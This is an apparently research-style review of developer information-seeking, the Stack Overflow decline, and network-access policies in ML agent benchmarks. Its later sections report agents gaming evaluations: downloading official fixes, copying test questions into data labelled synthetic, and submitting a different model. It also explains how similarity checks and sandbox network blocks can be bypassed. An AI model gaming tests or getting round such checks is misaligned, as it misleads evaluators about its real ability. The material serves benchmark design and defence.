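Few developers say they rely on AI alone. *Domain expertise still wanted* reports a February 2026 poll on how people learn, which Stack Overflow designed with OpenAI and published in March. Of almost 900 respondents, 1% used only AI, while 58% combined it with technical documentation, 54% with other online resources such as search and forums, and half with Stack Overflow. These figures are weaker evidence of continued reading than they seem, because someone who asks an assistant a hundred questions and opens one documentation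 page also counts as combining the two.

The poll gives a better idea of where developers look first. Experienced developers were about as likely to turn first to documentation (30%) as to AI (29%), while 36% of early-career developers and 39% of mid-career developers turned first to AI.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed engineers over time and found a similar change. In the second round, one participant wrote, "AI coding Assistants are my first source of information." Participants were not asked to rate information seeking, so the evidence comes from their written comments. These show that some engineers changed their habits, but not how many or by how much.

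### The fall in new questions

Public forums have lost far more activity than the survey answers alone suggest. According to PPC Land, Stack Overflow users posted 207,204 new questions in March 2014, the busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026. The yearly totals, from the site's public query tool, show when the decline accelerated.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the busiest year) | 2,183,926 |
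| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The monthly number of questions has not recovered since. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, repeated the count in late October and found 969 questions for September 2026.

Counts for individual months are inexact. The query tool leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real decline is probably steeper. Deletion could also explain why the count for July was 1,442 when checked in August but 1,175 when checked in October. It cannot explain why the count for June rose from 1,076 to 1,705 between the same two checks. PPC Land reports an increase from June to July, while Cornelißen's figures show a decrease. These discrepancies are small compared with the overall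 fall of about 99%.

The decline began well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By then, monthly questions had already fallen by almost half from their peak, to 109,120. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* mentions the rise of video answers and, from around 2020, of programming groups on Discord and Telegram, where asking a question was more relaxed. Many people also blame the site's treatment of newcomers. PPC Land cites a study of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, received no response or were given negative scores without explanation. A growing archive may also have reduced the need to ask.

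### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

A drop in Stack Overflow activity after ChatGPT's release could be a continuation of the earlier decline. To separate ChatGPT's effect from that decline, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT. Two were mathematics forums, and the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics. The other two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, and ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China.

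The team counted questions and answers together, for 48 weeks before the release and 25 weeks after it, and fitted this equation:

log(posts) = α + λ + β × Treated + error

α is each site's usual level of activity, and λ captures anything that affected all five sites in a given week, such as a holiday. Treated equals 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much Stack Overflow's activity diverged from that of the other sites after the release.

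Stack Overflow activity was about 15% lower on average over the six months than the comparison predicted, and about 25% lower by the end. Some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway, so the comparison sites probably lost some posts to it too, and the true effect may be larger. But the method assumes that Stack Overflow would otherwise have followed the same path as the other sites. The similar trends before the release support this assumption, but anything else that affected only Stack Overflow at that time would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

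The raw numbers also show a sudden change. Weekly posts fell gradually from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and then to 40,000 within six months. At the earlier rate of about 7,000 fewer each year, the last drop would have taken nearly three years. (The paper says more than five, which does not match its own rounded figures.)

The 25% estimate covers only the first six months. The number of questions asked per year fell by a further 86% between 2023 and 2025, as assistants improved and more developers adopted them. AI is a plausible main cause of that later fall too, but a shrinking forum can also drive people away because fewer users are left to answer.

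Other forums did not all shrink in the same way. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) finds no drop in Reddit posts asking for information, and its estimate rules out a decline of more than 3.4%. Its main study period ends before the summer of 2023, when assistants were much weaker than they are now, but the result is still evidence that people do not stop asking each other questions as soon as a language model can answer them. Stack Overflow may have been unusually vulnerable because many of its questions had short factual answers and many users found posting unpleasant.

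### Which questions people stopped asking

Questions on familiar topics were the first to decline after ChatGPT's release. Sharma, of the Wharton business school, and Li, of Tulane University, studied about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. They called a question novel if its tags had never appeared together before. Knowledge at Wharton reports that after the release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,669 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. By the seventh month, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total.

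A new combination of tags is only a rough sign of a new problem, because someone may ask an ordinary installation question about a library that did not exist a year earlier. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) found 6,503 tags that first appeared after ChatGPT's release, and any question with one of them is likely to count as novel. "large-language-model" was one of the ten fastest-growing older tags.

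Another measure gives a similar result. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), which covers 2020 to 2025, used the amount of material already on the site as a rough guide to how much AI models could have learned about each topic. After ChatGPT's release, share shifted from topics with plenty of material to those with little. The remaining questions also became harder on average.

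Novel questions have now mostly disappeared from the forum too, though later than familiar ones. In 2023, it was reasonable to infer from these findings that people still took their harder problems there. If 1,672 extra questions amounted to a rise of 3.9%, users had been posting about 43,000 novel questions a month. In September 2026 they posted 969 questions of every kind, so the number of novel ones must have fallen by at least 97%.

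Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting declined among users at every level of experience, not only beginners, and that the votes posts received changed little. Posts about JavaScript and Python, the main language for ML, fell more than the site's average.

A stored copy of Stack Overflow is now more useful in a sandbox with older libraries. It covers ML libraries up to about 2022 well, and its thousands of posts about shape errors remain useful because tensors still work the same way. But users posted only 12,322 questions on all subjects in the first seven months of 2026, so an ML library released that year can have very few questions about it. Official documentation and GitHub issues are much better sources for new releases. For the same reason, researchers can no longer learn what problems ML engineers have by collecting recent Stack Overflow questions.

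### Stack Overflow's reply

On 29 October 2026, Stack Overflow disputed reports that it was dead. In a post that Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes, the company's senior vice-president of community argued that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. Developers may now see an answer in their code editor that someone first wrote on Stack Overflow. The company says that AI developers use its content to train models and to give them reference material when they answer questions.

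The company sells access to this content, so it has a reason to emphasise its value, but the argument is sound for the existing archive. PPC Land puts the archive at roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and the count of new questions doesn't measure how many people or programs read it. The company also reports that in the 2026 survey, 16% of respondents said they visited the site more often to check AI answers, while 64% said they visited less for simple questions.

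The reply is less convincing about knowledge that nobody has written down yet. When a developer solves a problem with an assistant, the solution normally stays in a private conversation. Cornelißen adds that an assistant's answer lacks the date of a forum thread and the comments in which readers can warn that a solution stopped working in version 3. It is not yet known whether models can make up for the missing threads by using documentation and code. Stack Overflow has started testing a service where agents share solutions and check each other's, which might replace some of what people used to post.

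### How an assistant obtains an answer

An assistant can answer from what its language model learned in training, from the user's own files, or from a new search. If the engineer's script stops because her version of Transformers no longer accepts `evaluation_strategy`, a model that learned the argument's new name in training can tell her. A coding agent on her computer can look up the name in the installed library and run the script again. An assistant with a search tool can find the release notes and add the relevant passage to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation.

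Only the third method, search, is as current as the web. Companies now publish material specifically for it. Google, for example, offers AI tools about 40 million documentation pages, which it re-indexes every 24 hours, according to PPC Land. Search also lets an assistant link to the pages it used. In the 2026 survey, 93% of respondents considered it at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite sources. An assistant that answers from training has no retrieved page to cite, and may give a plausible reference that does not support the answer.

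An engineer who asks an assistant instead of using a search engine may still depend on the web, though she no longer sees the pages. Unlike an assistant with web access, an agent in a closed sandbox has only what it learned in training and the files on the sandbox's disk. It cannot find out what has changed since its training ended unless the builder stored that information there.

Cutting off network access therefore removes less of an engineer's normal help than the older studies of web search imply. The students in Brandt's study and the professionals in Xia's spent 15% to 19% of their time on the web, partly to recall details that a current model would know. The loss is greatest for recent information and downloads.

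Builders also need to check where searches run. In many tests, the agent's commands run inside the sandbox, but its language model runs on the provider's servers. If the provider also offers a search tool that runs on those servers, the agent may be able to search the web even though the sandbox's network policy blocks every site. To prevent this, the builder has to switch off the search tool as well as block the sandbox's connection.

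### Outdated library interfaces

Models that answer from training often suggest outdated code. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) explains that their training data contain programs for many versions of each library. An old name may appear far more often than its replacement, so the model may keep recommending the old interface after the library changes.

Wang and colleagues measured this with code-completion tasks for eight Python libraries. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) reports that the models used deprecated interfaces 25% to 38% of the time. All the tasks involved functions that had been replaced, so the rate for ordinary code would be lower.

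Other researchers tell the model which version of a library to use and test whether its code works with that version. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) and *When LLMs Lag Behind* summarise the main results.

| Test | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VersiCode | 2,207 versions of 300 libraries | GPT-4o scored over 50 points lower than on standard coding tests |
| GitChameleon | 116 Python problems | GPT-4o solved 39.9%, with ten attempts at each |
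| GitChameleon 2.0 | Successor to GitChameleon | Leading models solved 48% to 51% |
| LibEvolutionEval | Eight libraries | Accuracy was lower for recently released versions |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are much more capable, so these failure rates are probably too high for today's assistants. The LibEvolutionEval result is likely to hold for longer, because no model can learn in training about a library release that came out afterwards. An agent that runs its code can do better than a model that only writes it, because a removed argument causes an error that the agent can read and correct. But the agent gets no error when a library changes a default value, as scikit-learn did with gamma.

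Models can also write code that is too new for the installed version of a library. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) presents VersionExec, a test in which a model must write code for an older version of a library. The researchers run the code under both that version and a newer one. They kept only tasks for which a generated solution did not work under both, so a low score does not mean that most code fails on older versions. The problem still matters for sandboxes because their builders often pin library versions when they create a task, then use the task to test models for years. A newer model may try to call functions that the installed version lacks.

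Documentation for the right version helps less than one might expect. *When LLMs Lag Behind* cites an experiment in which retrieval improved success by up to 13.5% on Rust interfaces the models had not seen before. It also notes that a model may still follow its older knowledge when it has the correct documentation. A sandbox builder who supplies the right pages has given the agent a fair chance, so if the agent fails because it ignored them, the builder can attribute the failure to the agent.

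Some developers of AI tools correct the model's output instead. One method, ReplaceAPI, uses a list of old names and their replacements to revise the model's code. This works only for changes on the list, and the model is still more likely to generate the old name. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* discusses a more thorough approach, trying to remove the outdated knowledge from the model. That could cause trouble for engineers who still need the old names to maintain older projects.

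All these tests concern code for a library version that someone has already chosen. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* examines whether models choose secure and compatible versions. An engineer who lets an agent set up her project needs it to do both. In a sandbox with preinstalled libraries, the agent doesn't choose the versions, so its score reflects only how well it writes code for the ones installed.

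### Questions that only an experiment can answer

Some ML questions have no published answer for an assistant to recall or find. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies developers whose programs, such as a travel-booking chatbot, send written instructions, or prompts, to a language model. The team interviewed 16 developers, watched eight others change their prompts and surveyed 50 more, producing a list of 50 things these developers need to know.

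The team then checked 72 research and commercial tools against the list and found 16 needs that no tool addressed, including four of the most important. Even where tools existed, most developers found the information by hand. Part of the difficulty is that a language model can respond differently to the same input, so a developer has to try a new prompt many times to learn how it will behave, and another engineer's experience with a similar prompt is weak evidence at best.

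Assistants can still help people work out what to look for. Liang and colleagues describe a study of 145 developers by Al Haque and colleagues. The developers used language models to find new libraries, compare possible designs, recall things they had forgotten and identify keywords for web searches. Better keywords would have helped the participants in Brandt's study who searched for "javascript thread", and help finding them matters more now that fewer people post the same mistake in public.

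An agent that has to build a chatbot in a sandbox needs a language model to test its prompts on. If the chatbot will use a commercial model that runs on the provider's servers, the agent cannot do this central part of the job on a closed network, however much documentation the sandbox contains. The sandbox's builder can allow connections to that one service or put a smaller open model inside the sandbox. The agent can go through the same steps with the smaller model, but a prompt that works well on it may work badly on the commercial one.

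## Network access in current ML evaluations

ML evaluations have very different network policies. Some block every connection, some let agents reach a few chosen services, and some allow the open web but forbid agents to look up the answers. A few examples below come from neighbouring fields, such as computational biology and general programming, where agents need similar resources.

### The open web, with rules

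*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site for ML contests, into a test for agents. An agent gets a competition's description and data and has up to 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. The benchmark compares the agent's score with those of the people who originally competed.

MLE-bench (Chan et al.) lets whoever runs the test set the network policy. It asks evaluators to report whether the agent had internet access, along with its hardware, running time and any competition solutions in its prompts. A score is hard to interpret without this information, because an agent with internet access could find solutions on Kaggle or GitHub to many of the benchmark's competitions.

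The rules forbid agents to view those solutions. They also forbid an agent to fill in predictions from its own knowledge, since its language model may have memorised the answers in training. After the run, evaluators use GPT-4o to check the agent's logs for signs of rule-breaking, such as asking another language model for help. They also use Dolos, a plagiarism detector, to compare the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks from the competition. If the code is more than 60% similar to any of them, the evaluators disqualify the attempt and review it.

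The similarity check is easy to get around. An agent that read a winner's explanation and wrote its own version of the code could stay well below 60% similarity. Legitimate code can also resemble public code, as the widely shared course code in Yang and colleagues' study did. The logs are better evidence if they record every page the agent opened.

### Why evaluators restrict access

Many later evaluations block access instead of relying on rules, mainly to prevent agents from copying existing answers. *DoGBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write good software documentation. An agent receives a project's code, plus either a change to that code or a report of a gap in the documentation, and has to update the documentation. The project's own update is already public, and in an earlier version of the test, 31% of runs retrieved the original pull request, although the builders had disguised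 the project's identity. Another 6% copied from other agents' earlier attempts on the same machine. Each run now has a fresh container that can connect only to language model providers.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behavior in a language model being trained on 147 collections of tasks. In one collection, OpenSWE, agents had to fix bugs in public software, and the official fix was in the project's version history. After the researchers removed that history, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, while the others scored 0.05. The tasks in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, but probably not enough to explain a gap of more than tenfold. In another collection, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from network downloads.

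Leaks like these can do more lasting damage in training than in a test, where they make one score misleading. During training, they reward the model for looking for answers.

Evaluators also want their tests to be repeatable. If agents can install the newest version of a library, a task may become easier or harder between tests. *CODA-BENCH* (2026), a test of data analysis, runs every attempt in the same kind of container so that the results are comparable. But it lets agents install any other packages they need, and it specifies only minimum versions for its own libraries, such as pandas 2.1.0 or later. Attempts a year apart could therefore use different software.

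*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) measures research ability, and an agent that fails because two libraries conflict reveals little about that. The benchmark therefore provides a working set of libraries for each task. This makes sense for a test of research, but a test of ML engineering that did the same would leave out a real part of the job.

Cost matters most in training, where agents make a very large number of attempts at tasks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run with more than 100 million attempts in about four weeks. If agents had downloaded a 0.8-gigabyte model, roughly the median size on Hugging Face, in 1% of those attempts, the total would have been 800 terabytes. Reflection keeps copies of what agents download and can redirect package requests to its own mirrors. A mirror can also preserve a registry as it was on a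 certain date, which makes tasks more repeatable.

The remaining reason is security. Reflection warns that agents with unrestricted access can harm outside systems through their actions or the number of requests they send.

### No network

The strictest policy is to block every connection and install everything in advance. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) does this for a set of scientific tasks. The agent can read the task's public data files and run code with the preinstalled packages. The paper's reason is that with internet access, problems with published solutions would only test whether the agent can find those solutions.

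Even so, when a task comes with a collection of references, one version of the agent gets two extra tools for retrieving material from it. Similar tools could give an ML agent access to stored documentation and forum posts.

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox for training agents that removes the risk of leakage differently. A team at Meta started with 60 MLE-bench competitions and had language models invent new tasks with a similar structure. For example, a competition about identifying animals in photographs became a task about classifying road damage in 147 artificial, blurred images. Nobody has published solutions to these tasks because the data did not exist before. Each dataset has only 50 to 200 examples, which cut the average time to run an agent's code from 196 seconds to 14.

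The prompt tells agents to use only common libraries that are already installed and not to install anything. An agent that follows this instruction will behave much as it would if the package registry were blocked, but agents can ignore instructions, so builders who need certainty should also block the connection.

An engineer with only 147 photographs of damaged roads would probably adapt a pretrained image model. Under this restriction, an agent can do that only if the builder has stored a suitable one.

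Training in this restricted sandbox still improved results on real competitions. The largest model that Zhou and colleagues trained won medals in six of 22 MLE-bench competitions (27.3%), up from three (13.6%) before training. The size of the improvement is uncertain because these counts are small, but the result suggests that a sandbox can be useful for training even if it lacks many of an engineer's resources.

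### A connection only during setup

Builders can also open the network while an agent prepares an experiment and close it before the experiment starts. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this as it turns an idea for a small ML study into a paper. The agents search the scientific literature and design an experiment. The system then starts a container with a network connection, installs the libraries and downloads the data. Before the experiment script runs, firewall rules cut the connection, so the code cannot download ready-made results or send its own results elsewhere.

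This is the default policy. Users can instead choose no network, package installation only, or full access throughout.

An agent under the default policy must work out in advance what its experiment will need, which the engineer with the customer messages could not have done. Liu and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the system diagnose a failed experiment, change the code and run it again.

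Even so, 13 runs in one set of tests were invalid, and 11 of these stopped at a checkpoint that prevents the system from writing a paper without usable results. The causes included missing libraries, such as LightGBM, and datasets that would not load, such as FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The paper does not count each cause separately, so it is unclear how often a missing resource was to blame. According to the paper, the container includes a stored copy of FashionMNIST. An agent may therefore fail to use a resource that is already on the disk, perhaps because its code looks for the file in the usual place or tries to download it again.

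### Packages and models, but no datasets

Zarov and colleagues switch off the network where they can, but some of their tasks require downloads. For these, each sandbox has an ordered list of rules that allow or deny particular requests. All traffic passes through a proxy, a server between the sandbox and the internet, which refuses any request that no rule allows. In the ML tasks, agents can install packages from PyPI and download pretrained models, but they cannot download datasets from Hugging Face.

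A public dataset may contain the answers to a test, as happens with MLE-bench. Kaggle often keeps a competition's test answers secret even after the competition ends, so MLE-bench creates new tests by holding back part of the public training data, usually 10%. Anyone who downloads the original training file therefore has the answers to the new tests. A pretrained model can also leak them if it was trained on that file, but an agent would have to find that particular model.

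The ban also rules out legitimate uses of public datasets, such as finding more examples of a rare category.

Allowing or blocking whole sites is too crude for some tasks, because one site can host both a needed package and the answer. Zarov's team ran into this problem with bug-fixing tasks in Go. The public server for Go packages also offers later versions of the projects in the tasks, which include the fixes. The team therefore wrote rules that deny each task's own project, and copies of it under other names, before the rule that allows everything else on the server. A task based on an old bug in scikit-learn would have the same weakness, since PyPI offers later releases with the fix.

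The proxy can check the full address of a request, not just the site. When it refuses a request, it returns an error with the reason, so the agent's program stops immediately instead of waiting for a reply. The error also helps the agent tell a blocked site from a broken one, which could save it a lot of debugging.

The rules can change during a task. A sandbox can have broad network access while the builder's scripts prepare it, then switch to narrower rules before the agent's first command. The proxy closes any connection left over from the earlier stage. The proxy runs outside the sandbox because the agent has administrator rights inside and could alter almost any file there.

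Avalon's agents can also use web search and page-fetching tools, which could bypass these network rules if they run outside the sandbox. Evaluators therefore need to report both the rules and the tools.

### An allow-list with a way to ask for more

An ordinary allow-list works well if its builder can predict what agents will need. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) adds a procedure for needs the builder did not predict. In each of its 20 computational biology tasks, an agent gets the raw data from a published study and has to reproduce parts of its analysis, which may take up to 24 hours and require specialised software.

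The standing allow-list covers package registries, operating-system downloads and other routine software services. If the agent needs another page or file, it submits the address with a reason, and a separate language model approves or rejects the request. This model blocks anything that could reveal the answers, such as the original paper or its processed data, but allows software, documentation and general reference data, such as a species' standard genome.

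In ML engineering, the same procedure could give an agent access to an issue thread about an obscure bug without opening all of GitHub. But the agent has to supply the thread's address and, as is usual with an allow-list that doesn't include a search engine, it may have no way to find that address.

The model that decides on requests can also make mistakes. Researchers often post the same results in several places, and the model may not recognise an unfamiliar copy from its address. It may also block a harmless page, or allow a request from one agent but block the same request from another, which would make the agents' scores less comparable. Evaluators could record the requests and decisions and review a sample.

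Agents had access to package registries but sometimes still failed to set up the software. Koch and colleagues had a language model review every attempt, and it found these failures more often in the lowest-scoring attempts. The best of 13 models reproduced 48% of the required results. The instructions for each task name the methods and tools to use, so agents had less to look up than if they had to choose a method themselves.

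### Research tools and a filtered search

ResearchGym gives agents much broader access. Its five tasks come from ML papers published in 2025. The agent gets each paper's code and data without the new method that the paper proposed, and has to invent a method that beats the older ones. Garikaparthi and colleagues wanted agents to have the same outside resources as a human researcher, so they supply access to four services:

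- Hugging Face, for models
- Semantic Scholar, for finding and downloading scientific papers
- Kaggle, for datasets
- Exa, for general web search

The team limits the web search to material from before October 2024. It also blocks 160 addresses connected with the five papers, an average of 32 per paper, including code repositories, conference pages, project pages and copies on other sites. The length of this list gives an idea of how hard it is to block an answer by listing every place it appears.

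Limiting live web searches to pages from before a cutoff date is simpler than having agents search a web snapshot, which is a stored copy of pages up to a fixed date. But live pages can change or disappear, so the same search may give different results later. The date limit also hides documentation for newer software, so an agent working with a 2025 release would find only older instructions through search. This matters little if the task uses libraries from before the cutoff.

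After each run, another agent inspects the logs, saved versions of the code and file changes for signs of cheating, such as edits to the scoring program or suspiciously perfect results. The team tested this agent by planting known kinds of cheating, and improved its instructions until it detected them.

The agents rarely searched the literature for ideas, although their instructions strongly encouraged it. They usually settled early on one approach and tried small variations. The main agent, which used GPT-5, beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs. More searching might not have helped much, because agents that received a short description of the missing method still failed to beat the older ones. The agents seem to have had more trouble carrying out an idea than finding one. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at both.

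### What each setting provides

The table compares the six settings by an agent's access to the resources that ML engineers use. It describes access after the agent starts work, except where it mentions setup.

| Setting | Web search and forums | Documentation and issue threads | Packages | Pretrained models | Public datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Stored copies only | Stored copies only | Preinstalled only | Stored copies only | Stored copies only |
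| Connection only during setup | None during experiments | Stored copies during experiments | During setup | During setup | During setup |
| Packages and models, but no datasets | Blocked, unless the agent has a separate search tool | Stored copies, unless the agent has a separate search tool | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| Allow-list with requests | Single pages, on request | On request | Yes | On request | General reference data, on request |
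| Research tools and a filtered search | Yes, up to a cutoff date | Yes, up to a cutoff date | Prepared for each task | Yes | Yes |
| Open web, with rules | Yes, except solutions to the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except the test answers |

The table leaves out colleagues and an engineer's own earlier code, which are not on the public web. Evaluators usually exclude such help because they want to measure what one agent can do alone. *DoGBench*, for example, treats copying from other agents' earlier attempts as contamination, although a company might welcome an employee reusing a colleague's work.

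AutoResearchClaw provides a version of both. It saves lessons from earlier runs for use in later ones, and it can pause to let a person intervene. In a test on ten topics, 87.5% of its papers reached the passing score with expert guidance at a few important points, compared with 25% when it worked alone. Ten topics are too few for precise percentages, but the difference is large enough to suggest that an agent with full web access may still lack some of the most useful help an engineer gets.

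## How web access changes agents' scores

Web access can raise an agent's score in two ways. The agent may look up a function's arguments or a published method, as engineers routinely do, or it may find a finished solution to its task. Comparing scores with and without the web gives only the combined effect. To separate the two, researchers can let agents search a version of the web without the answers. They can also leave the answers online and count how many agents copy them.

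### Web snapshots

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) lets agents search a web snapshot dated 1 October 2026. A search returns up to ten results, and opening one gives the agent the page's text as it stood on or before that date. If the snapshot has no such text, the agent gets nothing, because the tool never falls back on the live page.

The team released its tasks after the snapshot date, so no stored page could discuss them. Some agents searched for solutions to the benchmark but found none. A snapshot also lets evaluators test next year's models on the same pages.

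The snapshot rarely returns material from after its cutoff date. In an audit, 3 of 300 searches for research papers and 1 of 300 searches for code libraries returned something that was too new or that the auditors could not date. A forecasting test suggests that live search with a date filter lets more later information through. A model forecast the answers to 150 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, after the answers were known. With the snapshot, it did about as well as the market price on the cutoff date. With only a filter on publication dates, it beat the market by 0.052 on the Brier score (the average squared error of the forecasts). Pages can gain new text after publication, so the filter let later information through. ResearchGym's date limit on live search may have the same weakness.

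Cole and colleagues found that search results from a snapshot slightly favored papers and packages that became prominent only later, so a snapshot does not recreate the search engine of its date. A snapshot also excludes answers only if it predates them. MLE-bench uses competitions that ended before 2025, so a snapshot recent enough to cover today's libraries would also contain the winners' solutions.

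### The search experiment in OWE-Bench

OWE-Bench has 26 engineering tasks written by domain experts, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Six are ML tasks:

- training an 8-billion-parameter language model to solve chess puzzles
- extending the length of text that a small language model can handle
- training a component that speeds up a language model's output
- finding vibration patterns that reveal faults in unfamiliar machines
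- writing fast GPU code for attention, a central operation in language models (two tasks)

The other 20 tasks cover software, physical engineering and scientific computing.

The team tested five models: GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3, Gemini 4 Argon and two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Each attempted every task eight times with web access and eight times without it, for 2,080 trials. The instructions differed only in a short passage that told the agent whether it had access. An agent with access could make up to 50 searches and 100 page requests. No agent could download packages, code, data or models, so the experiment measures only the effect of looking things up.

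Few agents used the search tool, so the team ran a follow-up experiment in which it told Opus and Sol to research earlier work on the problem before writing any code. A comparison group got the same instruction but could use only its existing knowledge and the contents of the sandbox. Scores in both experiments run from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect answer or the team's target for a very good result.

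| | Main experiment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 | 2 |
| Tasks | 26 | 5 |
| Trials with search available | 1,040 | 80 |
| Share of those trials that used the web | 13% | 99% |
| Change in average score | +0.003 | 0.000 |
| 95% confidence interval | -0.011 to 0.018 | -0.035 to 0.035 |

Search therefore made no measurable difference in either experiment. For comparison, when the team halved the time limit on five tasks, Opus and Sol scored 0.091 lower on average.

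The main experiment alone is weak evidence about agents that do search, because only 13% of trials used web access. Its interval allows an average gain of up to 0.018 across all trials. If access helped only the trials that used it, that would mean a large gain of about 0.14 in each of them. The follow-up makes a benefit that large much less likely, because nearly every agent searched and the interval still excludes an average gain above 0.035. However, the follow-up covers only two models and five tasks, and the team ran the comparison group two days later instead of at the same time.

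After correcting for testing 26 tasks, the team found no reliable difference on any single task. But each task had only 40 trials in each group, so the team could have missed a moderate benefit on one of the ML tasks.

The agents searched far less than people do. The students in Brandt's study went online 18 times each in a little over two hours, while most agents with a search tool never used it, even though their tasks allowed at least four hours.

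### Why search changed so little

The team's explanation is that agents already know the relevant methods but have trouble adapting them to the problem. A review of 363 trials that used the web supports this. Agents often named the right method before they searched. Of the 180 ideas from the web that reached a final submission, 132 also appeared in the same model's trials without web access.

The agents mostly used the web to look up details of the tools they were working with. In one Opus trial, the agent had already planned its GPU code, looked up the exact syntax of an instruction, and had a faster working program nine minutes later. In several Sol trials, the agent was missing the definitions of functions in DuckDB, a database library, and had working code minutes after finding them. Brandt's students looked up the same kind of reminders.

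Retrieved material changed the final submission in 110 of the 363 trials. The reviewers judged that it helped in 72 of these, made no difference in three and hurt in none, while the other 35 were unclear. These judgments are compatible with an average effect of zero because the reviewers could see that a search had solved a problem, but not how the agent would have managed without it. An agent without web access might have solved the same problem by trial and error an hour later. In each of three other trials, the agent lost two hours or more on ideas from the web that it later abandoned.

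The result fits ResearchGym, where agents that received a description of the missing method still failed to beat older methods. But the way the team chose its tasks makes a small effect from search more likely. It accepted a task only if adapting public work left a lot of engineering to do. Where it could run the closest public tools from start to finish, none scored above 0.259. The tasks also came with documentation and a fixed set of tools, so agents without search still had reference material and didn't need to find compatible library versions. Search could matter more for an agent that has to set up a new library.

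Agents in the main leaderboard runs could also search the snapshot. Scores measure progress from the starting solution (0%) to the team's target (100%). Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%, Opus 5.5 with 41.6% and Sol with 41.2%. On the six ML tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 60.2% and Sonnet 5.5 is second with 53.2%. Search changed the results so little that the leaderboard would probably look much the same without it.

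### Training a model with the open web

The OWE-Bench experiment leaves out downloads, which an agent can rarely replace from memory. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a task that depends on them. Each agent starts with a base model, a language model that has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The agent has ten hours, one H100 GPU and internet access to improve the model's score on a particular benchmark, but gets no training data or starter code. The four base models and seven benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice, make 28 combinations.

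In one run, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 used the web much as an engineer would have. Its task was to improve one of Google's Gemma models on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. It searched for a suitable public dataset, downloaded it and wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test. The first training session, on about 200,000 examples, ran out of time, so the agent cut the data to 20,000. When the trained model would not load, the agent found that a configuration file was missing and downloaded it from Hugging Face. After more than nine hours, the model's accuracy had risen from 0% to 37.3%.

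| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models, no training | 7.5% |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Best agent, March 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2% |
| Best agent, later conference version | 27.9% |
| Official instruction-tuned models | 51.1% |

The 27.9% comes from the version of *PostTrainBench* published at ICML. Official instruction-tuned models are base models that their developers trained to follow instructions, using far more computing power than one GPU provides in ten hours. The developers also wanted these models to be good at many things, while each agent had to improve only one score. On a test of calling software functions, an agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised a Gemma model's score to 89%, while Google's own instruction-tuned version scored 67%.

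The averages give more weight to some benchmarks than others. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

so a benchmark on which the official training brought only a small gain counts for more. Much of the agents' improvement may also come from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since a few worked examples in the prompt already raise the average to 18.1%.

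Every agent in PostTrainBench had internet access, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the web. Without downloads, though, the agents would have had to write all their training data themselves.

### When a download becomes cheating

Rank and colleagues forbade agents to train on the test questions or to submit a different model from the one they received. A language model checked each run's code and data for violations. When it found one, the run got the untrained base model's score.

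In one group of agents, the checks produced 23 flags for using test data, across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, had the most, with 12 flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Some agents loaded the test questions directly, and others copied them into data they described as synthetic. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train its model and submitted the official instruction-tuned version instead.

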